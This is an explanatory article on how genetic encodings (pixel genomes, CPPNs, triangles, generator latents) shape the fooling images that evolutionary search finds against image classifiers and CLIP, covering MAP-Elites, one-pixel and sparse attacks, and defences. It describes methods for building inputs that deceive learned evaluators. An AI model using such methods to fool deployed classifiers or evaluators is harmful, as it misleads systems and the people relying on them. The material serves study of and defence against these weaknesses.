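# Direct and indirect genetic encodings and the exploits that evolutionary search finds in learned evaluators

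## What are genetic encodings and learned evaluators?

Evolutionary search is a family of optimisation methods loosely modelled on biological evolution. A program scores each candidate solution in a population, discards most of the low scorers and replaces them with randomly altered copies of the high scorers. It repeats this process, often for thousands of rounds, or generations. The random alteration is called mutation, and the sorting by score is called selection. Some programs also mix the descriptions of two parents, which is called crossover. The method needs only the score, not a formula for it or its gradient (the direction in which a small change would raise the score fastest), so it also works on systems whose inner workings nobody can inspect.

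Mutation acts on a stored description of the candidate, called the genotype or genome. The program uses this description to build the phenotype, which here is usually an image. A genetic encoding is the rule for building the phenotype from the genotype. A learned evaluator is a trained model whose output serves as the score. It may be an image classifier, which has learned from labelled photographs to assign a probability to each category on a fixed list, or CLIP, a model that learned from pictures and their captions. CLIP turns an image and a caption into two lists of numbers, and the CLIP score measures how closely the lists point in the same direction.

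Write z for the genotype, g for the encoding and f for the evaluator. The chain is then

z → g(z) → f(g(z)),

and the search looks for a z that makes f(g(z)) as large as possible. Mutation works at the left end of the chain and selection at the right. The evaluator never receives z, and a mutation can change the picture only through g. So two searches with the same f but different encodings may end in very different pictures.

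For the first evolved pictures, f was a person. The biologist Richard Dawkins's program for *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) drew branching figures called biomorphs and bred each new generation from the one the user liked best. Sims (1991), in *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics*, applied the idea to plants, textures and animations. He kept a human chooser because a computer could not easily measure whether an image succeeds visually. This limited his populations to 20 to 40, while automatic searches usually used 100 to 1,000 or more. From the 1990s on, researchers tried to replace the person with a trained network. By 2014 classifiers recognised photographs well enough that Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used one as the only judge.

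### Ways of writing down an image

In a direct encoding, each gene sets only one part of the phenotype. For example, Nguyen and colleagues evolved 256 × 256 images using a genome that stored three whole numbers for each pixel (hue, saturation and brightness), or 196,608 numbers in total.

In an indirect encoding, one gene can affect many parts of the result. The best-known example for images is the compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN, a small evolved network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. Since the same network colours every pixel, a change to one of its connections can alter the whole image. The genome usually starts almost empty and grows as mutations add nodes.

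Shape primitives lie between direct and indirect encodings. Tian and Ha (2021), in *Modern Evolution Strategies for Creativity*, built images from transparent triangles, each described by ten numbers: six for the corners, three for the colour and one for the transparency. Fifty triangles therefore take 500 numbers. Each number acts as a gene that changes one triangle, so it affects many pixels, but only in the area that triangle covers.

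A grammar is a set of rewriting rules. The program starts from one symbol, repeatedly replaces symbols according to the rules, and then reads the result as drawing instructions. Lindenmayer systems, which produce plant-like shapes, are the usual example. A rule applies wherever its symbol appears, so one mutation can change every branch of the drawing.

A genome can also be a program. Sims evolved formulas, written in the programming language Lisp, that compute a pixel's colour from its position. A mutation might turn the absolute value of x into the cosine of x, or wrap a formula inside a new function. He chose formulas, which can grow new parameters, because he thought fixed lists of parameters put "solid boundaries" on what can appear.

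The last kind of genome is the input vector of a trained image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a picture. Evolving this vector is called latent variable evolution. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, searched the inputs of Stable Diffusion's decoder, which works from a grid one eighth the width and height of the picture, with four numbers per grid point. A 336 × 336 image therefore takes 42 × 42 × 4 = 7,056 numbers, while a pixel genome would need 338,688.

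| Encoding | What the genome stores | Numbers in the genome |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels (256 × 256, colour) | three values per pixel | 196,608 |
| Learned generator (336 × 336, colour) | the generator's input vector | 7,056 |
| Fifty triangles | corners, colour, transparency | 500 |
| CPPN | nodes, connections, weights, functions | varies, usually grows |
| Grammar or program | rules or formulas | varies |

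These sizes count the numbers the search has to set, but the picture also depends on information in g. For triangles, g is a few lines of drawing code, whereas a learned generator is a large network that has already learned the statistics of a great many photographs.

### MAP-Elites with image classes as the categories

Much of the early work on fooling classifiers used one particular algorithm, MAP-Elites, which keeps the best candidate so far in each of many categories. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe it in general form. Their running example is a search for the fastest robot at every combination of height and weight. Nguyen and colleagues used the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as the categories. Their search goes like this:

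1. The program makes a first population of random genomes, builds an image from each and runs the classifier, which returns a score for every class.
2. For each class, an archive stores the genome with the highest score so far, the champion of that class.
3. The program picks a stored genome at random, copies it and mutates the copy.
4. It builds the new image and runs the classifier on it.
5. Wherever the new image beats a class's champion, the new genome takes that place. One image can win several classes at once, or none.
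6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the budget runs out.

All the classes share the search's evaluations. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025), which repeated the 2014 experiments on newer classifiers, calculates the evaluations per class by dividing the total by the number of classes. A population of 400 over 5,000 generations makes two million evaluations, or 2,000 for each ImageNet class.

Sharing an archive across classes can also help, because a descendant of one class's champion sometimes wins a very different class. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better candidates in each category than separate searches did. But Nguyen and colleagues report that they got the same results when they searched for one class at a time, so the fooling images are not a by-product of the archive.

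In the robot example, some categories may stay empty. Mouret and Clune say this may be because no genome leads to them, or because one does and the search has not found it. Image classes never stay empty, because every image gets some score for every class. But when a class ends with a weak champion, the archive alone is not enough to tell whether the encoding cannot produce an image that scores well for that class or the search needed more time.

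### Reach, bias and locality

An encoding determines which candidates a search can produce (its reach) and makes some of them far more likely than others (its bias).

Dawkins's biomorphs show that selection cannot produce forms that the genetic encoding cannot represent. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* (Martin, Camargo and Louis, 2024) describes how nine whole-number genes define a set of lines, with the sideways lines in mirrored pairs. Every biomorph is therefore symmetric about its vertical axis, whatever its genes. Dawkins found another limit when he tried to breed starfish. His figures could look roughly like starfish but never had five-way symmetry, and he concluded that "the program itself would have to be rewritten for that" (quoted in *Speciation*, 2016).

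A pixel genome has no such limit and can produce every image of its size, including photographs. But if each value starts at random, all images are equally likely, and nearly all of them look like television static. The chance that a given row of 256 pixels is a single colour is about 1 in 10^1842. A search may therefore never produce the more orderly images, even though the encoding can represent them.

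Martin and colleagues measured the bias of the biomorphs by building all 46,118,408 genotypes within a fixed range of gene values. These gave about 9.8 million distinct shapes. Some shapes came from roughly 100,000 genotypes each, but most came from only two each. The common shapes were simple. The ninth gene partly explains this. It sets the number of growth stages, and when growth stops early, several other genes can take any value without changing the figure. But the bias towards simple shapes remained when Martin and colleagues held the ninth gene constant.

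Program genomes show the principle more starkly. Suppose a monkey types at random on a keyboard with M keys. The chance of typing the 1,000 digits 010101… directly is 1/M^1000. But an instruction to print "01" 500 times takes only 21 characters, and the chance of typing that is 1/M^21. Martin and colleagues give the general form as an upper bound,

P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK(x) + b),

where P(x) is the probability that a random genotype produces x, K(x) is an estimate of the length of the shortest description of x, and a and b are constants that depend on the encoding. Complex outputs cannot be common. Simple ones may be common, but some are rare too, because the formula only sets a ceiling.

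Selection does not necessarily remove an encoding's bias toward certain forms. In *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) evolved shapes made of self-assembling square tiles and gave every 16-tile shape the same fitness. Of the more than 13 million such shapes, the 17 most symmetric, about a millionth of the total, made up some 30% of the outcomes. In simulations with biomorphs, Martin and colleagues also found that a common shape can take over a population before a fitter but rarer one appears. Both studies model biological evolution with hand-set fitness rather than search against a trained network, so their numbers do not carry over to images, though the mechanism plausibly does. If an evaluator gives high scores to many kinds of image, a search will tend to find first the kind that its encoding produces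 most often.

A helpful bias can matter more than the range of shapes an encoding can express. Scarton and Hagg (2023), in *On the Suitability of Representations for Quality Diversity Optimization of Shapes*, ran MAP-Elites on the massing of buildings, with categories for built area and number of buildings. A direct encoding that could express every permitted shape filled 86% of the categories on average, while CPPNs, which are an indirect encoding, filled 98%. Another indirect encoding, which placed a fixed number of rectangles, filled only 69%, so indirectness alone was not an advantage.

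The way a search moves between candidates also depends on mutation locality, the degree to which a small change in the genotype makes only a small change in the phenotype. Pixel genomes have almost perfect locality because changing one gene changes one pixel. In a CPPN or a program, one mutation may change the whole phenotype. Tarapore, Clune and colleagues (2016) compared encodings for robot controllers in *How do different encodings influence the performance of the MAP-Elites algorithm?* and thought differences in locality probably caused the differences in their results.

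In *The Cost of Becoming*, Saad Saoud (2026) evolved controllers for a simulated walking robot under several encodings, each with 34 genes and the same mutation operator. In the direct encoding, the genes were the controller's settings. In the developmental encoding, they started a growth process that produced the settings. Saad Saoud mutated evolved parents and measured how well genetic distance predicted the difference between the resulting controllers. The correlation was 0.574 for the direct encoding and 0.394 for the developmental one. Under the direct encoding, 91% of mutants remained viable, compared with 65% under the developmental one, though the developmental mutants were more varied. Final fitness did not differ reliably. This is a single simulated task, but it shows that low locality can help a lineage explore more widely while making it more likely to lose working controllers.

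### Exploits, fooling images and adversarial perturbations

An exploit is a candidate that the evaluator scores highly although it lacks what the score was meant to measure. Something other than f, usually a person, has to judge whether a candidate is an exploit, and the answer depends on the purpose of the search. Tian and Ha evolved triangle pictures for captions such as "a picture of Tokyo" and welcomed abstract results, because they wanted abstract art. Someone who wanted a recognisable city could fairly call some of the same pictures exploits.

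The typical exploit against a classifier is a fooling image, Nguyen and colleagues' term for an image made from scratch that a model confidently labels as something people do not see in it. An adversarial perturbation is instead a small change to a real input that alters the model's answer. In the usual case, as described in the terminology for attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the American standards institute, people still recognise the original class and may not notice the change. For example, a model might label a perturbed photograph of a lion as a library, though people still see a lion. A fooling image that the model labels as a lion might look like static to people.

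Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, treats small adversarial perturbations and fooling images as opposite failures. The classical attack changes a real picture slightly to make the model mislabel it. Borji's reversed attack also starts from a real picture, but changes it by more than some threshold while keeping the model's label correct. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the attacked model still labelled every image correctly at the largest change, while a second, independently trained network got 48.5% right. A pilot with five people also found a gap between human and model. Gupta and colleagues consider fooling images the more serious fault in some respects, because the model is confident about pictures that rarely contained anything relevant to the class at any stage. For someone worried about tampering with road signs or medical scans, small perturbations are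 surely the more pressing problem. But an evolutionary search that starts from random genomes has no real picture to perturb, so it can be expected to find fooling images instead.

The distinction between the two is not perfectly sharp. Besides evolving images from scratch, Freiberger and colleagues also altered an existing picture until CLIP matched it to many unrelated captions. This worked only when they allowed larger changes than such attacks normally permit.

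## What does search find when every pixel is a gene?

With a pixel genome, evolution quickly found static that a digit classifier labelled with near-certainty, but against an ImageNet classifier it did not reach that confidence for most classes. Nguyen and colleagues ran both searches against convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters across a picture. The digit classifier, LeNet, was trained on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and misclassified 0.94% of new ones. The ImageNet classifier, AlexNet, was trained on 1.3 million photographs, and its top-ranked label was wrong 42.6% of the time.

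### The runs on MNIST and ImageNet

The MNIST genome held one grey value for each of 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 genes. The ImageNet genome held the 196,608 colour values described above. Every gene started as a whole number chosen uniformly at random from 0 to 255. To make a child, the program gave each gene a 10% chance of mutating, and halved that chance every 1,000 generations. It altered the chosen genes using polynomial mutation with a fixed strength of 15. This standard operator makes small changes more likely than large ones.

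On MNIST, every run took fewer than 50 generations to produce, for each of the ten digits, an image that looks like static rather than handwriting but that LeNet labelled as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. By generation 200 the median confidence was 99.99%.

Nguyen and colleagues suspected that LeNet was easy to fool because its training set was small, so they turned to ImageNet. They averaged the confidence over ten crops of each image: the centre, the four corners and the mirror images of all five. An average of 99% requires every crop to score at least 90%.

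After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was 21.59%, whereas pattern networks reached 88.11% after 5,000. The *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* gives AlexNet's median confidence on real photographs as 86.7% when its label was right and 33.7% when it was wrong. The median evolved static image therefore scored lower than the median misclassified photograph. For 45 classes, however, the search found static that scored 99% or more. A person who knows the label can make out a feature of the class in some of these images, but nobody would name the class unprompted.

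The ImageNet search also had 250 times as many genes, 100 times as many classes and the ten crops to satisfy, so the gap between the two results does not show that more training data protects a classifier. The mutation schedule may have held the search back too. A 10% rate changes about 19,661 genes per child, but after fifteen halvings the average is 0.6 genes per child. If the program followed the schedule to the end, more than half the children in the last quarter of the run were exact copies of their parents, and in the final thousand generations only about one in 27 differed from its parent. The 21.59% therefore applies only to this search and budget, and pixel genomes may be able to do better.

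### Why static can score at all

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that starts from a very simple classifier. Suppose the score for a class is a weighted sum of the inputs, and every weight has size w, though some are positive and some negative. Changing k inputs by an amount e, each in the direction that helps, adds

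k · w · e

to the score. If the directions are random, gains and losses mostly cancel. The average change is zero, and its typical size is only about

√k · w · e.

A sum of this kind does not depend on whether the picture has edges or shapes. If each of the 196,608 values in a random static image moves by one level out of 255, in the direction that raises the score, the image looks the same to a person. But its score rises by 196,608w, about six times the standard deviation of the scores of random static images. Anyone who knows which way to move each value can therefore easily make high-scoring static.

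Mutation doesn't use that information. A child at first changes k = 19,661 genes. If every change were helpful, the score would rise by 19,661 · w · e, but random changes typically move it by only 140 · w · e, and half the time they lower it. Selection discards the losses, and the mutations it keeps raise the score by about 112 · w · e on average. A gradient gives the helpful direction for every input at once, so one step of size e on all the genes adds 196,608 · w · e. Matching that step would take about 1,760 successful mutations, or some 3,500 attempts. MAP-Elites also spreads its attempts over a thousand champions. On MNIST a child changes only about 78 genes, so random changes move the score less than helpful ones by a factor of 9 instead of 140, which is consistent with the much faster search there.

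The same sum shows that halving the mutation rate slows the search early on, because a child with half as many changed genes typically gains less by a factor of √2. Later, when most genes already have helpful values, a large random change would mostly undo earlier progress, so small mutations are safer.

Goodfellow and colleagues' training experiments also show the difference between random and aligned changes. They attacked a digit network by moving every pixel a fixed amount in the harmful direction, and it misread 89.4% of the attacked digits. Training on digits with random noise of the same size left the error at 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another. Training on digits with the aligned changes reduced the error to 17.9%.

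### Where the linear picture fails

The square-root rule holds surprisingly well for real networks, even though they are not weighted sums. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that if the boundaries between classes are fairly flat, random noise must be about √d times larger than the best-aimed change to alter a label, where d is the number of inputs. For an ImageNet network this factor is about 400. They also considered an attacker who can choose the best combination of m random directions, which is closer to what evolution does over many generations. This reduces the factor to √(d/m), or 10 when m is 1% of d. Measurements on four networks came within about 10% of this formula on average. These results concern changes to real pictures, so they support the argument about static only indirectly.

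The linear account is not literally true, though. Many networks are made of linear pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced exactly where a network passes from one piece to the next. It found more crossings along the gradient-based attack direction than along random ones, the opposite of what a locally linear network would show. Linearity alone also doesn't make a classifier easy to attack. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes two artificial classes of 100 × 100 images that a linear classifier separates perfectly. The usual attack on this classifier turns an image of one class into a genuine image of the other.

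The network's confidence in a class depends on how far that class's score exceeds all the others, so a mutation that raises the target class's score may raise a rival's just as much. Goodfellow and colleagues expected this to make any one class harder to target as the number of classes grows, which may also help explain the weak ImageNet result.

### Regions far from any training image

Nguyen and colleagues attribute these high scores to the use of discriminative models, which learn only p(y|X), the probability of label y given image X. Such a model divides the space of possible images among its classes, and the region it assigns to "lion" may be much larger than the part that contains lions. An image deep inside that region can score highly even if it is far from every photograph. A generative model learns the joint probability p(y, X), which also gives p(X), the probability of seeing such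 an image at all. The program could discount the label if p(X) is tiny, as it should be for static. Nguyen and colleagues could not test this on ImageNet because the generative models of 2014 did not scale to such images.

There is good evidence for the first half of this explanation. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 samples of random noise to a digit network, and it gave some digit more than 50% probability in 98.35% of cases. They concluded that evolution was "overkill", except perhaps on ImageNet. However, about half of their noise values were negative, which no real MNIST pixel can be. The errors also fell on only a few classes, with 45.3% classified as fives and none as eights, so evolving static for every digit is a harder task.

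Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved a more general result in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Under a mild condition on the weights, multiplying almost any input by larger and larger numbers makes a ReLU network's confidence in one class approach 100%. ReLU networks, a common kind, are built from finitely many linear pieces, so the scaled input eventually stays within a single piece. Each class's score then changes at a constant rate, and the fastest-growing score pulls further ahead of the rest.

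Pixel values have limits, so the theorem does not strictly apply to images. But when Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise and then clipped the values to the valid range, ordinary networks still gave over 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of the images. In another test, a gradient search close to each smoothed noise image raised the average confidence of their MNIST network from 46% to 100% and that of their CIFAR-10 network from 82.5% to 100%.

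The second half of the explanation, that generative models would resist fooling images, is less secure. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a generative digit model with small perturbations, and it misread 97.5% of the altered images. This shows that being generative is no general protection, although the test didn't use fooling images. Newer diffusion classifiers, which reuse an image generator to judge how well each label accounts for a picture, resist small perturbations far better, according to *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024). But their confidence comes from comparing the labels with one another, so one label can win by a wide margin even when the picture is very improbable under all of them.

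Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, designed a classifier to avoid this problem. It trains a separate generative model for each digit and adds a small constant to each digit's likelihood when calculating confidence. When all the likelihoods are tiny, the constants dominate and the confidence spreads evenly over the ten digits. This is in effect the discount that Nguyen and colleagues had in mind. It depends on the generative models assigning low probability to strange images, and Hein and colleagues cite work in which generative models assigned high probability to such images.

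Discriminative classifiers can also be made less confident on unfamiliar inputs. Radial basis function networks, whose outputs fade with distance from stored points, made no confident errors on Goodfellow and colleagues' noise. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that an added output class can stop confidence from growing without limit. Hein and colleagues kept the network's design and trained it to give low confidence on noise. This cut their CIFAR-10 network's confidence on plain noise to 10%, which is chance level, but a gradient search near the noise still raised it to 98.5%. Only training on noise found by such a search lowered that figure, to 11.2%. Resistance to fooling images therefore probably depends on whether confidence falls with distance from the training data, and a generative model is only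 one way to achieve that.

### Gradient ascent on the same pixels

Nguyen and colleagues also made fooling images by gradient ascent, which computes how each pixel affects the network's confidence in the target class and adjusts all the pixels together to raise it. They started from the average ImageNet image, which is nearly uniform, added noise with a standard deviation of one brightness level out of 255, and followed the gradient until AlexNet's confidence reached 99.99%. The results are mostly unrecognisable, but blurry traces of the target class's features make them look different from both evolved static and pattern-network images.

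The supplementary material reports experiments that restrained the search. Shrinking the image's deviation from the average by 1% at each step made the pictures more recognisable and lowered the mean confidence to 98.6%. Stronger blurring and smaller steps made some pictures clearer still, but many classes never reached 99% confidence.

These images show that a pixel genome alone does not make static inevitable. Both methods used the same classifier and nearly the same encoding, since each can set every pixel separately, but they differed in the starting image and in how they changed it. Evolution began with full-strength static and changed pixels independently, so there was little selection pressure to remove the static. Gradient ascent began with an almost blank image, and neighbouring pixels changed in related ways because they pass through the same filters.

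### Searches that change only a few pixels

Later gradient-free work mostly altered real photographs, and much of it changed very few pixels. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, evolved a genome of five numbers: a pixel's two coordinates and its red, green and blue values. They used differential evolution, which builds each new candidate by combining existing ones, with a population of 400 and at most 100 generations.

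The attack's best-known success rates, 64% to 73% on three networks, come from an altered version of CIFAR-10 and include pictures that the networks had already misclassified. On correctly classified pictures from the original set, the rates were 23% to 35%. The attack changed AlexNet's label on 16% of 150 ImageNet photographs. Random guessing on the altered set had success rates of 50%, 42% and 16% against the three networks, so vulnerable pixels were common for two of them.

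Su and colleagues argued that their result casts doubt on the linear account because it involves no accumulation of small changes. The result does show that many small changes aren't necessary. But their single pixel could change by any amount, and if the photograph is already close to a boundary, a large change e can make up for a small number of changed pixels k.

With so few pixels, blind search is also at much less of a disadvantage. The gap between aligned and random changes is a factor of √k, which is 140 for Nguyen and colleagues' first mutations but about 7 for 50 inputs. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) changed 50 of the 50,176 pixels in ImageNet photographs. Its program keeps one candidate, randomly swaps some of the chosen pixels and their colours, and accepts the new version only if it scores better. Within 10,000 evaluations, it raised the error rates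 of two networks to 98.2% and 95.8%. The best gradient attack with full access to the networks reached 87.0% and 81.2%. Croce and colleagues attribute the difference to the all-or-nothing choice of pixels, which suits random swaps better than the smooth steps of a gradient method.

Newer methods have overtaken this one. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) treats BruSLeAttack, from 2024, as the strongest sparse attack that needs only a model's scores. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, by Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026), examined 32 studies and found that most still used differential evolution and many relied on small test sets. It lists the weaknesses of transformers, the architecture behind many recent image models, among the open questions.

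## What does search find with pattern-producing networks?

When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the pixel genome with a CPPN, the search found images for most of the 1,000 ImageNet classes that AlexNet assigned to the intended class with high confidence. The images had stripes, grids, symmetrical shapes and patches of colour instead of static. Some slightly resembled the class, though not enough for people to name it. Some of this regularity comes from the classifier, but much of it comes from how a CPPN generates images.

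### How a CPPN draws an image

A CPPN passes a pixel's x and y coordinates through a network of simple functions. Each node multiplies its inputs by their connection weights, adds the results and applies its own function to the sum. In Nguyen and colleagues' networks, this function could be a sine, a sigmoid (a smooth step from low to high), a Gaussian (a bell-shaped curve) or a straight line. The networks output a grey value for MNIST, and hue, saturation and brightness for ImageNet.

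Consider a small network that draws a grey picture. Let x run from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right, and y from −1 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Two hidden nodes, g and s, lie between the inputs and the output:

g = exp(−(2x)²)

s = sin(10y)

brightness = ½g + ½s

The Gaussian node g is 1 in the middle and falls equally to the left and right, reaching 0.37 at x = −0.5 and x = 0.5, so the picture has left-right symmetry and is lightest down the middle. The sine node s depends only on height and adds horizontal stripes, which are brightest at y = 0.79, 0.16 and −0.47.

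Suppose a mutation changes the weight from 10 to 12. The bright stripes become narrower and move to 0.65, 0.13 and −0.39, and a fourth appears at −0.92. To produce the same change, a pixel genome for a 256 × 256 grey picture would need mutations in most of its 65,536 genes, each by the right amount.

Larger networks feed the output of one node into another. If a new node takes only g as input, its pattern must also be symmetric, whatever its function. For example, sin(10g) draws vertical stripes that mirror each other across the middle. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) point out in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that later nodes can inherit the symmetry of earlier ones this way. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) gives an example from Picbreeder, a website where people bred CPPN images by choosing the ones they liked. In the network that draws a butterfly, the patterns of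 individual hidden nodes are also highly symmetric.

A CPPN can also repeat a part with small differences. Stanley (2006), in *Exploiting Regularity Without Development*, gave a network sin(10x), sin(10y) and the distance from the centre of the picture as inputs. Because the sines repeat across the picture but the distance does not, the network produced a grid of similar motifs whose centres differed slightly.

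CPPNs favor these regularities but are not limited to them. *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) notes that a CPPN can in principle represent any image, and that the choice of functions determines which patterns it produces easily. Fine detail is harder to produce, and *Fourier-CPPNs for Image Synthesis* (2019) describes CPPN images as overly smooth. A CPPN could draw one particular picture of static, but it would probably have to be very large, and a search that starts with small networks is unlikely to reach it.

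### Why the networks start small

Nguyen and colleagues started their CPPNs with no hidden nodes, a custom that comes from NEAT, a method for evolving a network's structure along with its weights. Stanley and Miikkulainen (2002) give two reasons for it in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies*. Every connection adds a weight that the search has to set, so a small network is easier to improve. A large random network also starts with many parts that selection has never tested, and the process does little to remove them.

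NEAT adds a node by disabling an existing connection and putting the node in its place, with a weight of 1 on the incoming connection and the old weight on the outgoing one. This keeps the mutation's initial effect small. In a CPPN, however, the new node gets a random function, and replacing a direct connection with a sine can change the picture considerably. NEAT also makes networks compete mainly with others of similar structure, which gives a new node some generations to become useful.

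Stanley and Miikkulainen tested starting with small networks on a standard control problem, balancing two poles on a moving cart. NEAT needed 3,600 evaluations on average. A version that started with random networks of one to ten hidden nodes needed 23,033 and failed in 5% of runs. These results are weak evidence about images, but Stanley's experiments with pictures show how networks grow when they produce images. He bred a picture of a spaceship, and its network grew from 4 hidden nodes and 17 connections to 9 hidden nodes and 38 connections. As the network grew, the spaceship gained tail fins and a cockpit and kept its left-right symmetry.

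A search against a classifier produces the simplest pictures first because its networks start small. With no hidden nodes, each colour channel depends on a single weighted sum of x and y, so it can vary in only one direction and produces plain gradients or straight bands. More complicated shapes require more nodes. If a fairly simple picture already scores close to 100%, the search has almost nothing to gain by making it more complicated.

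### Confidence on digits and photographs

On MNIST, CPPNs did not produce the recognisable images that Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for. Within a few generations the search found unrecognisable images that LeNet labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence, and by generation 200 the median confidence was 99.99%, the same as for pixel genomes. Only the form of the images differed from the pixel results. Images for 1 tended to have vertical bars, and those for 2 a horizontal bar in the lower half, where a handwritten 2 often has its base. The *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* shows the same tendencies across 50 separate runs, along with similar patterns for 3 and 8, which share their right-hand curves.

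On ImageNet, the encoding changed the scores as well as the form of the images. Over five runs, the median confidence was 88.11% for CPPN images, against 21.59% for images evolved from pixel genomes over four times as many generations. Many CPPN images scored 99.99% or more. Real photographs had a median of 60.3%, and even those that AlexNet labelled correctly had a slightly lower median than the CPPN images. Requiring high confidence therefore doesn't guard against these images. A cut-off at 88.11% would reject about half of them, but also more than half of the photographs that AlexNet labels correctly.

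The gap between the encodings is too large to be chance, though the pixel search's shrinking mutation rate may explain some of it. There is also good reason to expect CPPNs to do better. A CPPN mutation changes whole stripes, edges or areas of colour together, and the filters of a convolutional network respond to such coordinated changes. The effects of random changes to separate pixels mostly cancel out, so one CPPN mutation can plausibly move the score much further, up or down, than a pixel mutation can.

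Averaging the confidence over ten crops probably favoured regular images too. The left and right corner crops of a 256-pixel image are 29 pixels apart. In an image of random noise, this shift puts an unrelated value at every input of the classifier, but a grid or a set of stripes looks much the same after it. Symmetry also helps, because half of the crops are mirror images of the others, so a picture with perfect left-right symmetry produces only five different crops.

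### Features that single out a class

Many of the ImageNet pictures contain a recognizable feature of their class. The image for "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, the one for "starfish" has the blue of water and the orange of the animal, and the one for "remote control" has a grid of buttons. A person who knows the label can often guess why the classifier assigned it.

Nguyen and colleagues call such features discriminative because they separate one class from the other 999. If few other classes have red stitching on white, the stitching alone may be enough for a high baseball score. In that case, nothing selects for the ball's round shape or for the hand, glove or grass usually seen with it. The bars for 1 and 2 also fit this account.

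The variety of the images supports it too. The pictures differed greatly from class to class, although the search could in theory have used nearly the same picture for every class, with an invisible adjustment for each. The encoding probably contributed to this variety. An adversarial perturbation is usually a faint pattern with a different value at each pixel, which a small, smooth CPPN is poorly suited to drawing. Such a network can much more easily change a colour or add a row of dots.

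### Removing the repeated parts

Many of the CPPN images repeat one motif. CPPNs tend to repeat things anyway, so the repetition might have nothing to do with the classifier. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the extra copies from finished images by hand and ran AlexNet on the edited versions. In many cases the confidence fell slightly. The extra copies had therefore raised the score, so selection favored images that had them.

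They concluded that such networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features, such as textures and parts, more than the overall structure of an object. A remote control has a limited number of buttons in a certain arrangement. If the classifier had learned that arrangement, an image filled with repeated buttons should score lower than one with a single normal set, not higher.

The small drop makes the result harder to interpret. One or two copies may have been nearly enough, in which case most of the repetition came from the encoding. But confidence is also a poor measure near its upper limit. A fall from 99.99% to 99%, for example, cuts the odds in favour of the label from 9,999:1 to 99:1. Comparing the class scores before the classifier turns them into percentages would show more clearly how much each copy adds. Removing a part by hand also leaves an altered patch, which may itself affect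 the score.

Evidence from another method makes it less likely that the repetition comes only from CPPNs. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work that used gradient ascent on pixels to produce images for ImageNet classes. Those images also had repeated parts, such as several pairs of fox ears in one picture, although a pixel encoding has no tendency to repeat anything. So repetition does raise the classifier's score, and a CPPN can produce it easily because a single sine node can generate a row of copies.

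### Related classes and separate runs

Within one run, closely related classes often ended up with similar images. One type of image scored highest in three lizard classes, and another in three classes of small, fluffy dog. This is partly because the images share ancestors. Under MAP-Elites, an image that scores well for one lizard class can also replace the best image so far in related lizard classes, and its descendants then adapt to each class.

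A second run produced a different type of image for the same lizard and dog classes. AlexNet must therefore classify several quite different patterns as the same lizard or dog, and which pattern a run finds first depends on chance. Many of the images also fooled a second network, so some of the patterns are not specific to one network.

The search did worst on classes 157 to 286, which include dogs and cats. ImageNet has far more categories for these animals than for, say, cars. Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results, and both may be true.

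One explanation is that AlexNet learned dogs and cats better than other classes. At about 1,300 photographs per class, the dog and cat classes together have about 169,000 pictures of similar animals. With that many examples, the network may rely less on accidental features that a search can exploit. If so, larger training sets should make classifiers harder to fool.

The other explanation is competition between the classes, which Goodfellow and colleagues also expected to make fooling harder. The last step of the classifier, the softmax, turns the class scores into percentages that add up to 100:

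confidence in class i = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(s₁₀₀₀)),

where sᵢ is the score of class i. To reach high confidence for "Japanese spaniel", an image must score well for that breed and much lower for the Blenheim spaniel and every other similar dog. If ten breeds have the same score, none of them can exceed 10%. For 99% confidence against one close rival, the target's score has to be 4.6 higher than the rival's. Against 100 rivals with equal scores, it has to be 9.2 higher.

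Summing the confidence over all the dog classes would help distinguish the two explanations. If AlexNet gave an image 5% for each of 19 breeds, its total for dogs would be 95%, and the low score for any one breed would not show that the network was harder to fool about dogs. A low total would support the first explanation.

### What people had already bred with CPPNs

The unrecognisable results would mean much less if CPPNs could not draw recognisable objects, or if AlexNet gave senseless labels to every CPPN image. Images from Picbreeder can be used to check both possibilities. Picbreeder users saw 15 images at a time and picked the ones they liked, and the program bred the next 15 from those. They could also continue from an image someone else had published. By August 2010 the site had more than 7,500 published images, including faces, animals and landscapes.

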